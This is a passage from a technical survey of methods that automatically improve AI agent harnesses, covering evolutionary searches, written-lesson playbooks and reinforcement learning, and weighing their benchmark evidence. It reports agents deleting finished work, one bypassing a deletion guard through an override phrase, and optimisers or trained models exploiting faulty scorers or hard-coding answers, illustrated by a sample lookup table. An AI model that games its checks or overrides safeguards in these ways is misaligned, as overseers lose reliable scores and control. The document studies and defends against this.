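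Ten rounds with GPT-5.4, starting from an agent with only a shell tool, took about 32 hours and raised the success rate from 69.7% (124 of 178 rollouts) to 77.0% (137 of 178). Codex, OpenAI's hand-designed programming agent, scored 71.9%. Selection bias probably inflates the gain, because the best version of the run was chosen and reported on the same tasks. During the first round, another agent also searched the web for the prompts, settings and code of leading Terminal-Bench agents. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) switched this agent off in its own tests, on the grounds that it imports solutions already fitted to the benchmark.

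One task shows why a code change can work where an instruction fails. The agent had to write a program that renders an image. In both rollouts before the change, it produced the correct image, checked it, and then deleted it while tidying up, although the prompt warned against destroying finished work. In round 5 the optimiser added a guard to the shell tool. Once a final check passes, the guard records which files the check used and refuses commands that would delete them. Successes rose from 0 of 2 rollouts to 2 of 2, and the traces show that the guard blocked the deletion both times.

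The agent could still override the guard by adding a special phrase to a command. On another task it did this and deleted a web page it had just published. After the optimiser removed the override for such cases, that task also went from 0 of 2 to 2 of 2.

The recorded predictions show how well the optimiser understood its own edits. About a third of the tasks it expected to fix were fixed, roughly five times the rate for random guesses. But it foresaw only 11% of the tasks its edits broke, about twice the random rate. An explanation of why an edit should help is therefore a poor guide to whether the edit is safe, and the builder has to test for broken tasks separately.

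Lin and colleagues also added parts of the final harness to the starting agent one at a time. The agent scored 75.3% with only the new memory, 73.0% with the tools, 71.9% with the middleware and 67.4% with the system prompt, which is lower than it scored with no additions. They conclude that the gain comes from the parts that prompt optimisers cannot change. The pattern is plausible, but the standard error of each difference is up to 5 points, so the ranking is uncertain.

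### A model that repairs its own harness

Meta-Harness often uses a strong model to improve a weaker model's harness. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent's own model propose the edits, and requires each edit to pass a regression test, which checks that it has not broken what worked before.

1. Run the agent on the learning tasks and group the failures that share a cause, such as a missing output file after a long exploration.
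2. Have the same model propose several small edits, each aimed at one group of failures and limited to certain parts of one file.
3. Test each edit separately on the learning tasks and on a second set whose traces the model never sees.
4. Accept an edit only if neither set's score falls and at least one rises. Merge the accepted edits and repeat.

On 64 Terminal-Bench tasks, the open model MiniMax M2.5's score rose from 42.2% to 53.9%. Its final harness contained three edits. One told the agent to create a first version of the required output file as early as possible, and another corrected a label for images in tool calls. After 50 tool messages, the third told the agent to stop repeating itself, summarise what it knew and take the smallest remaining step. Builders usually set this kind of strategy by hand.

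Zhang and colleagues tried three models on three benchmarks, and every final harness beat its starting point on both sets of tasks. They call the second set held-out, but they use it to decide which edits to keep, so it is a set of selection tasks in the sense used here. The acceptance rule is better at stopping harmful edits than useless ones, and it makes a gain on both sets likely even without a real improvement. With 43 tasks in one set and 21 in the other, each run twice, an edit with no effect would still pass about 28% of the time by luck.

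Many of the gains are too large for this to explain. GLM-5's score rose from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that span several simulated apps. But the starting harness was deliberately minimal, so the search had a lot of room to improve it.

### Searching a tree of harnesses

HarnessFlow uses the same kind of tree search as AFlow, but each point in the tree is a complete harness. A coding agent still writes each new version, and a formula picks which of the five best harnesses so far it starts from. The formula gives 65% of the weight to a harness's score and 35% to how rarely the search has rewritten it. Within that 35%, a harness that has never been rewritten gets four times the weight of one rewritten three times. The coding agent can also copy from a library of ready-made parts, such as code that shortens long tool results.

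Hong and colleagues allowed 15 attempts per benchmark and ran every harness five times on each task. They kept the test tasks separate from the search, which makes their evidence stronger than the Terminal-Bench results above. All harnesses ran on GPT-5.4 mini. The table shows the average test score over six benchmarks and the score on one of them, SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks.

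| Harness | Average of six benchmarks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 58.59% | 67.10% |
| Codex | 64.82% | 68.70% |
| Meta-Harness | 65.53% | 68.80% |
| HarnessFlow | 69.48% | 75.40% |

HarnessFlow beat Meta-Harness by 3.95 points on average when each method got 15 attempts, about a quarter of what Meta-Harness usually gets. When the team repeated the searches with the larger GPT-5.4 on three of the benchmarks, the gap was 1.87 points. In a separate test, using only the scores or only the rewrite counts to pick the next harness lowered the average over three benchmarks by more than 5 points. The reported margins of error come from running each finished harness five times, so they do not show how much the results would vary if the whole search were repeated.

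On SWE-bench Verified, the winning harness came from four successive edits, which raised the score on the search's own tasks from 67.6% to 79.2%. The edits let the agent look up the project's history, made it use a compatible Python interpreter, helped it find functions by name, and shortened very large patches. The gain on the test tasks was 8.3 points instead of 11.6, as expected from selection bias. The project history edit also needs to be checked for leaked fixes, because on SWE-Bench Pro the history contained the correct fix.

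Each search took about 8,000 rollouts (16 harnesses, about 100 tasks, five runs each). At the airline's price of 10 cents per rollout, that would cost 800 dollars, not including the coding agent. Running each harness once on the 50 selection requests would cost 80 dollars, but the standard error of each score would be 7 points.

Newer work applies the idea to agents already in use. *HyperHarness* (2026) generates a harness for each user from that user's history. It cites related proposals such as *Continual harness*, on adapting an agent online, and *Harness²*, on recursive harnessing for an "open world".

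### Which models are good at this

All of these systems depend on the model that writes the edits, the optimiser. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) compared five models in that role on four benchmarks: OfficeQA (questions about office documents), BrowseComp-Plus (web research over a fixed set of pages), Terminal-Bench and GAIA. Each model ran in three coding agents, with three runs for each combination of model, agent and benchmark, or 180 runs in all. The optimiser could see every result and trace on the learning tasks but only an average score on the selection tasks. The team then scored its final harness on held-out tasks.

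Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the optimiser achieved:

$$g = \frac{E(H^+) - E(H_0)}{1 - E(H_0)}$$

Here $E(H_0)$ is the held-out score of the starting harness and $E(H^+)$ is that of the final harness. If the airline agent's score rose from 0.60 to 0.70, $g$ would be $0.10/0.40 = 0.25$. The table gives the average gains when all five models used the same coding agent, mini-swe-agent.

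| Optimiser | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Across both shared coding agents, Opus 5 clearly ranked first of the five models and Terra clearly ranked last, but three runs were too few to separate the middle three. Later releases within a model family generally did better.

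The starting point mattered even more than the optimiser. On Terminal-Bench, the average gain was 0.309 from an empty stub, 0.132 from a simple loop and 0.019 from OpenCode, an existing open-source agent. On GAIA, the main searches started from a stub that scores zero, and the best combination of model and coding agent reached 0.45. OpenHands, another existing agent, scored 0.508 without any changes. A builder should therefore try existing harnesses first and search from the best one, expecting a small gain.

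Some of the gains also came from spending more on each request. In one run the paper describes, Opus 5 made the OfficeQA agent attempt every question three times in parallel and merge the answers, and the last three versions of the agent raised that number to four, five and six. A builder could do that without any search, and *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that repeating attempts can match harness evolution when the search cost is included.

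The optimisers opened full traces in only 7 of the 180 runs, and optimisers that spent more of their actions reading results tended to gain less. This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, but they withheld the traces in a controlled test, whereas Ursekar and colleagues report a correlation among optimisers that also had a summary of each case. That correlation may arise because struggling optimisers read more. Editing more kinds of component went with larger gains on all four tasks, though this may only reflect effort.

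### Writing a good harness and benefiting from one

Writing good harness edits and benefiting from them are different abilities, and a builder can use different models for each. HarnessOpt-Bench measures the ability to write edits by changing the optimiser while keeping the agent's model fixed. Lin and colleagues measured the benefit by running different models in their evolved Terminal-Bench harness. The harness raised the score of GPT-5.4, which wrote it, by 7.3 points at the reasoning effort used in the search, but by only 2.3 at medium or extra-high effort. It raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 10.1 points, Qwen 3.6 Plus's by 6.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's by 5.1.

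These tests are small, and each gain alone could be partly luck, but all five were positive. Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models rely more on the routines built into the harness, while stronger ones can work them out. Weak models can also write useful edits. In the Self-Harness experiments, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model, raised its own Terminal-Bench score from 18.0% to 36.7%.

Ursekar and colleagues ran their final harnesses on two models that the optimisers had not used. On the three tasks that did not start from an empty stub, every harness kept only part of its gain on these models. The airline could pay for a strong model to write the harness and run it with a cheap one, as long as the cheap model attempts the tasks during the search.

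### What the optimiser must not be able to edit

An optimiser keeps whatever raises the score, and once it can write code, the quickest way to raise it may be to change the scoring. Even a rewrite that makes a test easier by accident will look like an improvement, and the search will build on it. The tests and scoring code therefore have to stay outside the files the model can change.

| Locked item | What could go wrong if the optimiser could edit it |
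|---|---|
| Tests and correct answers | The expected result changes to match what the agent already does |
| Scorer | Failed rollouts receive a passing score |
| Records of earlier runs | Failures disappear from the evidence for the next edit |
| Permission checks | The agent finishes more tasks by skipping a confirmation or a fare rule |
| Model settings, budget and time limits | The score rises because the agent uses a stronger model or more computing, with no better design |

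Lin and colleagues make the run records, the scorer and the model settings read-only because the optimiser might otherwise take shortcuts, such as disabling the scorer, swapping the model or increasing the reasoning budget. They also forbid it to delete the original system prompt, and their instructions forbid solutions written for one particular task.

An instruction is a weak safeguard, since the optimiser may misread or ignore it. HarnessOpt-Bench therefore keeps the held-out tasks, the passwords for model services and the code that enforces the budget off the optimiser's machine. The harness needs the same restrictions, because the optimiser wrote it and it runs during every test. Otherwise it could read an answer file that the optimiser cannot open, or call a more expensive model with the agent's access key. To prevent this, Ursekar and colleagues run each candidate harness in an isolated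 environment without special privileges, and send every model call through a gateway that allows only listed models and counts their use.

Some information must also stay hidden from the optimiser, even if the optimiser cannot change it. *StarHarness* (2026), a method for business software, shows the optimiser traces from the learning tasks but nothing about individual selection tasks, not even which ones failed. This makes it harder for the optimiser to write rules that fit particular selection tasks. Ursekar and colleagues note that repeated feedback can still reward tricks that suit one fixed set of tests, so they call their benchmark resistant to such tricks but not immune.

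Narrower permissions can also make the search more reliable. Commercial harnesses run to tens of thousands of lines, according to the field overview *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), and a model that rewrites whole files easily breaks them. Many systems therefore let the optimiser add small functions at fixed points, such as before a model call or after a tool call, or edit only certain parts of a separate copy.

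For the airline, the writable folder could contain the instructions, the tool descriptions and the code that prepares each model call. The past requests, the spending limit and the program that compares the final bookings would be on another machine. The fare and confirmation rules would stay in the booking system, so a rewritten harness would still have to obey them.

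## Keeping experience as written lessons or training it into the model

Even a well-optimised harness fails in new ways once it is in use, and the traces of those failures contain what the agent needs to avoid repeating them. The airline can keep that knowledge as text, by saving a note about date formats and showing it to the agent in later conversations, or in the model's weights, by training on many rollouts until the agent no longer needs the note.

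### A note after each failure

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early agent that learns from written notes. After each failed attempt, a language model reads the trace and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do instead. The agent then retries the task with the note in its context. It keeps only the latest one to three notes, because the models of the time could not process long texts.

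In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. After failing, it wrote a note that the lamp was on desk 1, and its second attempt succeeded. With GPT-3 and up to 12 attempts per game, the agent solved 130 of 134 games. An agent that retried without notes stopped improving after six or seven attempts and ended 22 percentage points lower.

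These figures count a game as solved if any attempt succeeds, so the method needs tasks the agent can restart. The airline cannot restart a conversation after its agent has changed the wrong booking. A note about desk 1 also doesn't help in any other room.

The agent also needs a way to detect its failures. For programming tasks, Reflexion wrote its own tests and stopped once a program passed them. On the HumanEval benchmark, only 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong, and GPT-4's success rate rose from 80% to 91%. On a similar benchmark, MBPP, 16.3% of the passing programs were wrong, and the success rate fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests but kept the notes, GPT-4 solved 26 of 50 hard problems, compared with 30 when it had neither tests nor notes. Notes also didn't help starchat-beta, a weaker open model, which stayed at 26% on HumanEval.

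### Rules compiled into a manual

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoManual*, aimed for lessons that carry over to new tasks.

1. A planner model attempts a training task by writing code, with the current rules in its context.
2. A builder model reads the trace and decides whether the main error came from a missing or wrong rule, or from the planner ignoring a correct one. It then adds or updates rules. Each rule starts with the situations it applies to, and has an example and a log of the rollouts behind it.
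3. If there are too many rules, another model looks up the traces they came from, merges overlapping rules and deletes redundant ones.
4. After 36 training tasks, a last model sorts the rules by situation and writes them up as a manual.

The planner uses each new rule on the next task, so a bad rule may cause a visible error that the builder can then correct. On the 134 unseen ALFWorld games, GPT-4-turbo solved 97.4% with the manual, compared with 76.8% for ReAct and 85.9% for Reflexion. When the team wrote the rules only after collecting all the traces, the success rate was 90.7%. AutoManual needed one human example, while ReAct and Reflexion used twelve.

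In another test, an agent saved its successful programs and reused them, but wrote no rules. It solved 88.1% of the games overall but only 39.2% of those that required moving two objects, compared with 90.2% of those games with the manual. A saved program repeats one particular route, so it fails if the two objects are not where they were in the original game. The earlier ablations of ReAct showed the same weakness in agents that copy their examples.

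AutoManual puts every rule in the context at once, and Chen and colleagues expect this to become impractical in larger environments. The planner also sometimes did not follow the rules, and adding more rules would not fix that.

### A playbook that grows entry by entry

Having a model rewrite the whole store after each task can keep it short, but a single rewrite can also make the agent less accurate. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an example on AppWorld. After 60 updates, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached with no notes. The paper calls this *context collapse*.

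Their own method, ACE, edits its store of lessons instead of rewriting all of it. The store, called a playbook, is a list of short entries, each with an identifier and two counters, helpful and harmful. The agent attempts a task and marks which entries helped and which misled it. A second model extracts lessons from the trace, and a third turns them into a few new or changed entries. Ordinary code then merges these entries into the playbook, updates the counters and removes near-duplicates. An entry for the airline might read "no. 42, helpful 9, harmful 0: flight tools accept dates only in the form 2027-03-13".

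The table gives test scores with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model. The AppWorld figure averages four measures of success.

| Method | AppWorld | Financial documents | Medical diagnosis | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent or prompt | 42.4 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 47.8 |
| GEPA | 46.4 | 72.5 | 76.4 | 52.2 |
| ACE | 59.4 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 52.9 |

ACE's lead is largest on tasks that depend on many specific facts, such as how an app's interface behaves. On database queries, the two methods perform equally well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks, including HotpotQA, do better with a short general instruction. A stronger model also gained less from the playbook. On the easier AppWorld tests, ACE added 17 points with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 6 with GPT-5.1.

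#### Wrong lessons

ACE can learn without correct answers if the environment reveals mistakes. On AppWorld, where failed code produces an error message, it scored 57.2 without correct answers. On FiNER, a task of labelling terms in financial reports, nothing shows whether a label is right. When ACE learned from the test questions as it worked through them, without the answers, its accuracy was 67.3%, below the unaided model's 70.7%.

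To measure the effect of bad lessons, the team had a model insert harmful ones on purpose. FiNER accuracy fell to 66.7% with a harmful lesson at every step, but only to 76.1% with one every fifth step, compared with 78.3% for an untouched playbook. Occasional errors therefore matter little, as long as most of the feedback is sound. A systematic error is more dangerous, because every later rollout seems to confirm it. The simulated agent that learned to grant unreasonable refunds received good ratings for them, so ACE's counters would have marked that lesson as helpful. The counters record the model's own judgments, so checking an important entry still requires an ablation.

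#### What the playbook costs

The paper gives two conflicting counts of rollouts. In one, ACE uses 75% fewer than GEPA (357 against 1,434), and in the other it uses 43% more (2,075 against 1,455). The second count seems to treat each of ACE's model calls as a rollout, at about 20 calls per task, but to count only complete attempts for GEPA. Tokens are a fairer measure. ACE used 39 million input tokens while learning, against GEPA's 204 million. ACE's figure covers one pass through the 90 training tasks, but the scores in the table allow up to five, which would use about 196 million tokens at the same rate. Most of the gain comes from the first pass, since a one-pass version still scored 56.8 on AppWorld.

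The finished playbook also adds about 14,000 tokens to every model call. In a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input came from the provider's cache, which cut input costs by 82.6%. Shorter prompts benefit from caching too, so a long playbook still costs more per call than a short prompt.

### Lessons that change the harness for one task

ACE uses the same playbook for every task, while *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) selects from a bank of stored experience. For each training rollout, the bank records the task, the harness, the trace, the score and a diagnosis that attributes a failure to one of six parts of the harness, such as its tools or its handling of output. Every few rounds, a model also condenses repeated failures into general patterns.

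When a new task arrives, the system retrieves the general patterns and the past successes and failures whose instructions are most similar, then adjusts the harness for that task. For example, a lesson can lead it to raise the limit on reply length. The bank doesn't change during testing, so a misjudged new rollout can't corrupt it, but the agent also stops learning. Retrieving only the most similar cases keeps the context from growing with the bank, but it may pick the wrong ones, because requests with similar wording can need different steps.

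With GPT-5.3-Codex, MemoHarness solved 80.6% of 18 held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 72.2% for Codex. That gap is one and a half tasks, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. On FinanceAgent, a benchmark of financial analysis, the score rose from 0.600 to 0.767. Huang and colleagues did not test the experience bank separately from the rest of the harness search in every setting, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from remembered experience.

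MemoHarness was also cheaper than Codex on those 18 tasks, at 6.89 dollars against 10.28. It read more input tokens, 14.2 million to Codex's 8.2 million, but a larger share of them were cached. Based on the paper's token counts, fresh input cost about 1.75 dollars per million tokens and cached input a tenth of that. Without caching, MemoHarness would have cost about 28 dollars and Codex about 17. An agent that serves only a few requests an hour may lose this saving, because the provider may empty its cache between requests.

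### Reinforcement learning on rollouts

The alternative is to train the model so that it needs no reminder. The common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

1. Take a training task $q$ and have the current model attempt it $G$ times, which gives rollouts $o_1$ to $o_G$.
2. Score each rollout to get $r_1$ to $r_G$.
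3. Compute how much better or worse each rollout did than the group.
4. Adjust the weights slightly, so that the text the model wrote in the better rollouts becomes more likely and the text in the worse ones less likely.
5. Repeat with other tasks and the updated model.

Step 3 uses the *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the airline's agent attempts one request eight times and succeeds twice. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If the agent succeeds six times instead, the advantage is 0.58 for each success and −1.73 for each failure. An attempt with the rarer outcome therefore has a stronger effect on the weights.

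If all eight rollouts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the request contributes nothing. This happens to 2% of requests when the success rate is 60%, but to 66% ($0.95^8$) when it is 5%, so GRPO makes slow progress on tasks the model can hardly do. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more rollouts per prompt than other methods, because it judges each rollout only against the others in its group.

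Step 4 raises the following objective, here in the form given by the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

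Here $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces rollout $o_i$, so $\rho_i$ measures how much more likely the new weights make that rollout than the old ones did. If $A_i$ is positive, raising $\rho_i$ increases the objective only until $\rho_i$ reaches $1 + \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the clip function replaces any $\rho_i$ above 1.2 with 1.2, so a rollout with an advantage of 1.73 and a ratio of 1.5 counts as $1.2 \times 1.73 = 2.08$, not 2.60. This limits how much the weights change on the evidence of eight rollouts. The last term is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, that grows as the model moves away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

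GRPO scores the whole rollout, so every step in it gets the same credit, good or bad. If the airline's agent writes "13 March", gets an error, corrects the date and succeeds, training makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. Training discourages the mistake only over many rollouts, because those that contain it fail more often. A written note can fix the error after a single failure.

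### Planning that nobody prescribed

Reinforcement learning explains why many current models plan without a pattern like ReAct. The best-known case is R1-Zero, from the *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) project. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), DeepSeek trained it with GRPO, using only rule-based rewards for correct answers and for following a set format. DeepSeek gave it no human examples of reasoning, yet during training it began to check its own work, reconsider earlier steps and try different strategies. A plausible explanation is that replies containing a check were right more often, so training made checks more common. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that R1-Zero's replies grew longer as its results improved.

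According to the same paper, a system prompt still required R1-Zero to use a particular reasoning format throughout training. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added further training stages to produce the final R1.

R1-Zero worked on problems with a single answer, but an agent must also decide how much to investigate before it commits. *DeepDiver* (2025) uses GRPO to teach an agent how intensively to search the open web. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (HASE; Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows in detail how such behaviour changes. HASE trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to name one of 22 diseases from a patient's description of symptoms. At each turn, the model could either answer or first read and edit the files that retrieve earlier cases and arrange its notes. No instruction specified when to do each. A correct answer earned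 a reward of 1 on the first attempt, 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third, and reading or editing files earned nothing by itself.

| Per training rollout | First phase | Second phase | Fifth phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 1.24 | 3.61 | 3.56 |
| Times the model read a file | 0.10 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| Edits to files | 1.14 | 2.38 | 2.36 |

The model initially acted almost at once, then began looking at its files first and kept doing so. These averages don't show whether it investigated more on hard cases than on easy ones, as it would if it had learned *when* to plan.

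### An 8-billion-parameter model that edits its own harness

HASE trains the model and improves the harness in the same process. An edit to a file first affects only the rollout that made it. If the edited harness leads to a better answer than the current harness does, the edit becomes a candidate. At the end of each phase, ordinary code tests the best candidates on 50 validation cases and keeps the winner for all later rollouts. HASE doesn't need the separate coding agent that Meta-Harness relies on.

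On 212 test cases, with the files frozen and one attempt each, HASE got 87.0% right, compared with 59.4% for the untrained Qwen3-8B with five worked examples. Using the larger, 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, Meta-Harness got 86.8%, within the margin of error of HASE's score, and ACE got 77.8%. HASE changed both the files and the weights, so this test doesn't show how much each contributed.

Two comparisons suggest that training adds something that better files cannot. In a geometry task, the model had to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them was as large as possible. Its score levelled off at 0.0219 with frozen weights but reached 0.0361 with training. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for another system, SIA, which scored 50.0% on a test of legal knowledge when it updated only its harness and 70.1% when it also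 updated its weights.

HASE also lets the model edit a scorer, but not the final one, so the rule that an optimiser must not touch its own tests still holds where it matters. In a task of packing circles into a square, the researchers supplied an editable scorer that checked neither overlaps nor the square's edges. The model soon found "solutions" that scored 35.46 on it and 0 on the final scorer, which was correct. HASE rewards a change to the faulty scorer only after such a disagreement, and only if the change removes disagreements without breaking earlier cases. The first repair added the missing checks, and a later one tightened a tolerance that the model had begun to exploit. The final packing scored 2.635983, equal to the best result of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. The airline has no such perfect scorer for customer satisfaction.

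### Training against sensitivity to wording

Training can also target brittleness directly, most simply by using several phrasings of each instruction. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the trainable weights, the gradients from at least two phrasings pointed in opposite directions, and that averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of the total change.

His remedies adapt techniques for merging separately trained models. Suppose three phrasings produce gradients of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 for one weight, which have an ordinary average of 0.13. Prompt-TIES discards the smallest values, finds the sign that most of the rest share, and averages only the values with that sign, which gives 0.25. Prompt-DARE discards values at random and scales up the others to compensate.

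When all of a model's weights could be trained, these methods nearly halved the variance of results for individual examples across phrasings, with little loss of accuracy. Halving the variance reduces the spread by about 30%, so some sensitivity to phrasing remains. Ordinary training on many phrasings gave the highest average accuracy but did not reliably make individual results more stable. Methods that penalised the model for answering two phrasings differently worked on data similar to the training data but not on new kinds of data. The thesis covers four models and tasks that need one answer, so the methods' benefit for agents is untested.

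### What people still write by hand

Training permanently removes some hand-written text. A reasoning model doesn't need the ReAct examples, and a model trained on the airline's tools would not need the note about dates. Other choices move from the prompt to the training set-up, but people still make them by hand. DeepSeek's researchers chose R1-Zero's format prompt and reward rules. Luo and colleagues chose which files the model could edit and the discount for second and third attempts. The ALFWorld agents trained on one set of sentence templates lost about a third of their successes or more on reworded requests, so they had come to depend on the wording of their training set.

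Training also makes a mistake in the set-up harder to find. A person can read a prompt and delete a false rule, but if a reward favours a shortcut, as the faulty circle scorer did, the shortcut is spread over billions of weights and can be found only by testing the model.

### Choosing between text and weights

| | Written lessons | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Any model, including a rented one | A model whose weights the builder can change, and hardware to train it |
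| Experience needed | 36 training tasks for AutoManual, 90 for ACE | Thousands of rollouts (HASE used 1,024 per phase on the geometry task) |
| Cost per request afterwards | Longer input at every step | No added text |
| Correcting a mistake | Edit or delete an entry | Train again |
| Moving to another model | Copy the text, with some loss | Start again from the new model |
| Typical failure | Wrong, outdated or overly specific lessons | Dependence on the wording and rewards used in training |

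Written lessons keep part of their value when the model changes. MemoHarness improved all six other models it was tested on by 4 to 23 points, without a new search. AutoManual's manual, written by GPT-4-turbo, let GPT-3.5-turbo solve 86.2% of ALFWorld games, about twice its score with ReAct. But the gain depends on the model that reads the text. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that weak models gained little from improved prompts, memories and tools, while mid-level models gained most. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote updates about as useful as those of Claude Opus 4.6, so a builder may not need an expensive model to write the lessons. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) claims that contexts written by its method lose 4% to 7% less than others when they move from a strong model to a weak one, which implies that some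 loss is normal.

For the airline, running costs would favor training over a written playbook only at a very large scale. A playbook as long as ACE's adds 14,000 tokens to each of six steps, or 84,000 per conversation. At the prices implied by MemoHarness's bill, those tokens cost about 1.5 cents if the provider has cached the text. Without caching they cost about 15 cents, more than the whole conversation costs now. Training with 24,000 rollouts would cost 2,400 dollars, excluding hardware. Replacing a cached playbook would recover that only after more than 160,000 conversations.

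How long a piece of knowledge stays true is a good guide to whether to write it down or train it into the model. An airline's fare rules may change next month, so they belong in text that an employee can correct the same day. Skills that every conversation needs and that rarely change, such as using the booking tool or asking for confirmation, are candidates for training if the airline ever runs its own model. Until then, it can keep a playbook of perhaps 50 short entries, add a new one only when a tool error or a corrected booking confirms it, and delete entries that no longer help.

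## Checking that an automatic improvement is real

Suppose the airline's search returns a harness that gets 37 of the 50 selection requests right, up from 30 with the old one. Selection bias explains part of such a gain. The new harness may also contain answers to particular requests, make more attempts at each one, depend on a quirk in the test data's layout, or suit only one model. There is a separate check for each of these.

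### Held-out tasks

The crudest false improvement is a table of answers. An optimiser that reads traces along with the correct outcomes could add this code to the airline's harness:

```python
KNOWN = {"X7KQ2M": "change to the 10:40 flight",
         "P4LD9T": "transfer to staff"}

def before_first_step(booking_code):
    return KNOWN.get(booking_code, "")   # goes into the prompt
```

If the table had an entry for each of the 20 learning requests that the agent used to fail, the agent could get all 50 learning requests right. It would still get only about 60 of the 100 held-out requests right, because the table contains none of their booking codes.

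Real optimisers produce milder versions of this. In one experiment in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, a model revised the harness after each attempt at a single task. For a task that involved counting the tokens in a dataset, it added facts about that dataset's columns to the prompt. The next attempt passed, but those facts don't help with any other task.

The same study, from the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere, tested whether harness evolution produces anything reusable. It split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for learning, 10 for selection and 34 held out. It used Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), the system of Lin and colleagues, starting from an agent with only a shell tool. On the held-out tasks, the evolved harness raised the score by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, left it unchanged with GPT-5.4, and lowered it by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4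 mini. The average score across the three models was 63.2% before and after.

That experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points. It ran three models twice on 34 tasks, which gives 204 rollouts for each harness and a standard error of nearly 5 points on the difference.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a gain in a larger test, reported in *Harness Compass*. Their method, HarnessCompass, learned from 50 of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and they scored the result on the other 450. The agent used GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off.

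| Harness | 50 learning tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness (shell tool only) | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| HarnessCompass | 66.0% | 60.4% |

HarnessCompass gained 8.8 points on held-out tasks, which is at least 2.7 standard errors. AHE kept only about a third of its gain, which is consistent with the flat result on Terminal-Bench.

Zhang and colleagues credit a rule they call the generalization gate. It bans any edit that names a particular task, test or private function, and it requires every piece of advice to come with a condition that the agent can check on an unfamiliar task. With the gate alone, the harness scored 62.0% on the learning tasks and 58.4% on the held-out ones. When the team then let the agent comment on how usable it found the harness, the learning score rose to 66.0% but the held-out score fell to 55.8%, so the learning score was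 a poor guide to held-out performance. A final step that merges edits more carefully raised the held-out score to 60.4%. The held-out scores differ by 2.0 to 4.6 points, and the standard error of each difference may be as high as 3.3 points, so the order of the three versions is uncertain.

In *Evo-Bench*, nine models each spent up to 20 rounds rewriting one harness for an agent that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models saw results on 160 tasks, and the researchers scored each final harness on 448 others. All nine beat the starting score of 29.7, by 6.2 to 16.6 points.

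Two features of the benchmark make these gains larger than a builder should expect:

- The researchers chose tasks whose scores had risen and fallen with the quality of the harness in a preliminary experiment. They dropped 397 of 2,329 candidates that showed no such link, and favoured the most sensitive of the rest.
- The starting harness had a shell tool but no tool for searching the web. Search tasks supplied about 13 of the 16.6 points gained by the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote its own search and page-reading tools. On office tasks it gained 3.2 points.

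Even so, a set of existing human-built harnesses, one for each kind of task, scored 47.5, slightly above the best evolved harness at 46.3. Each model ran only one search, so the ranking of the nine models is uncertain. There is still good evidence that harness evolution can produce gains on new tasks, mostly when the starting harness lacks something obvious.

### A matched budget

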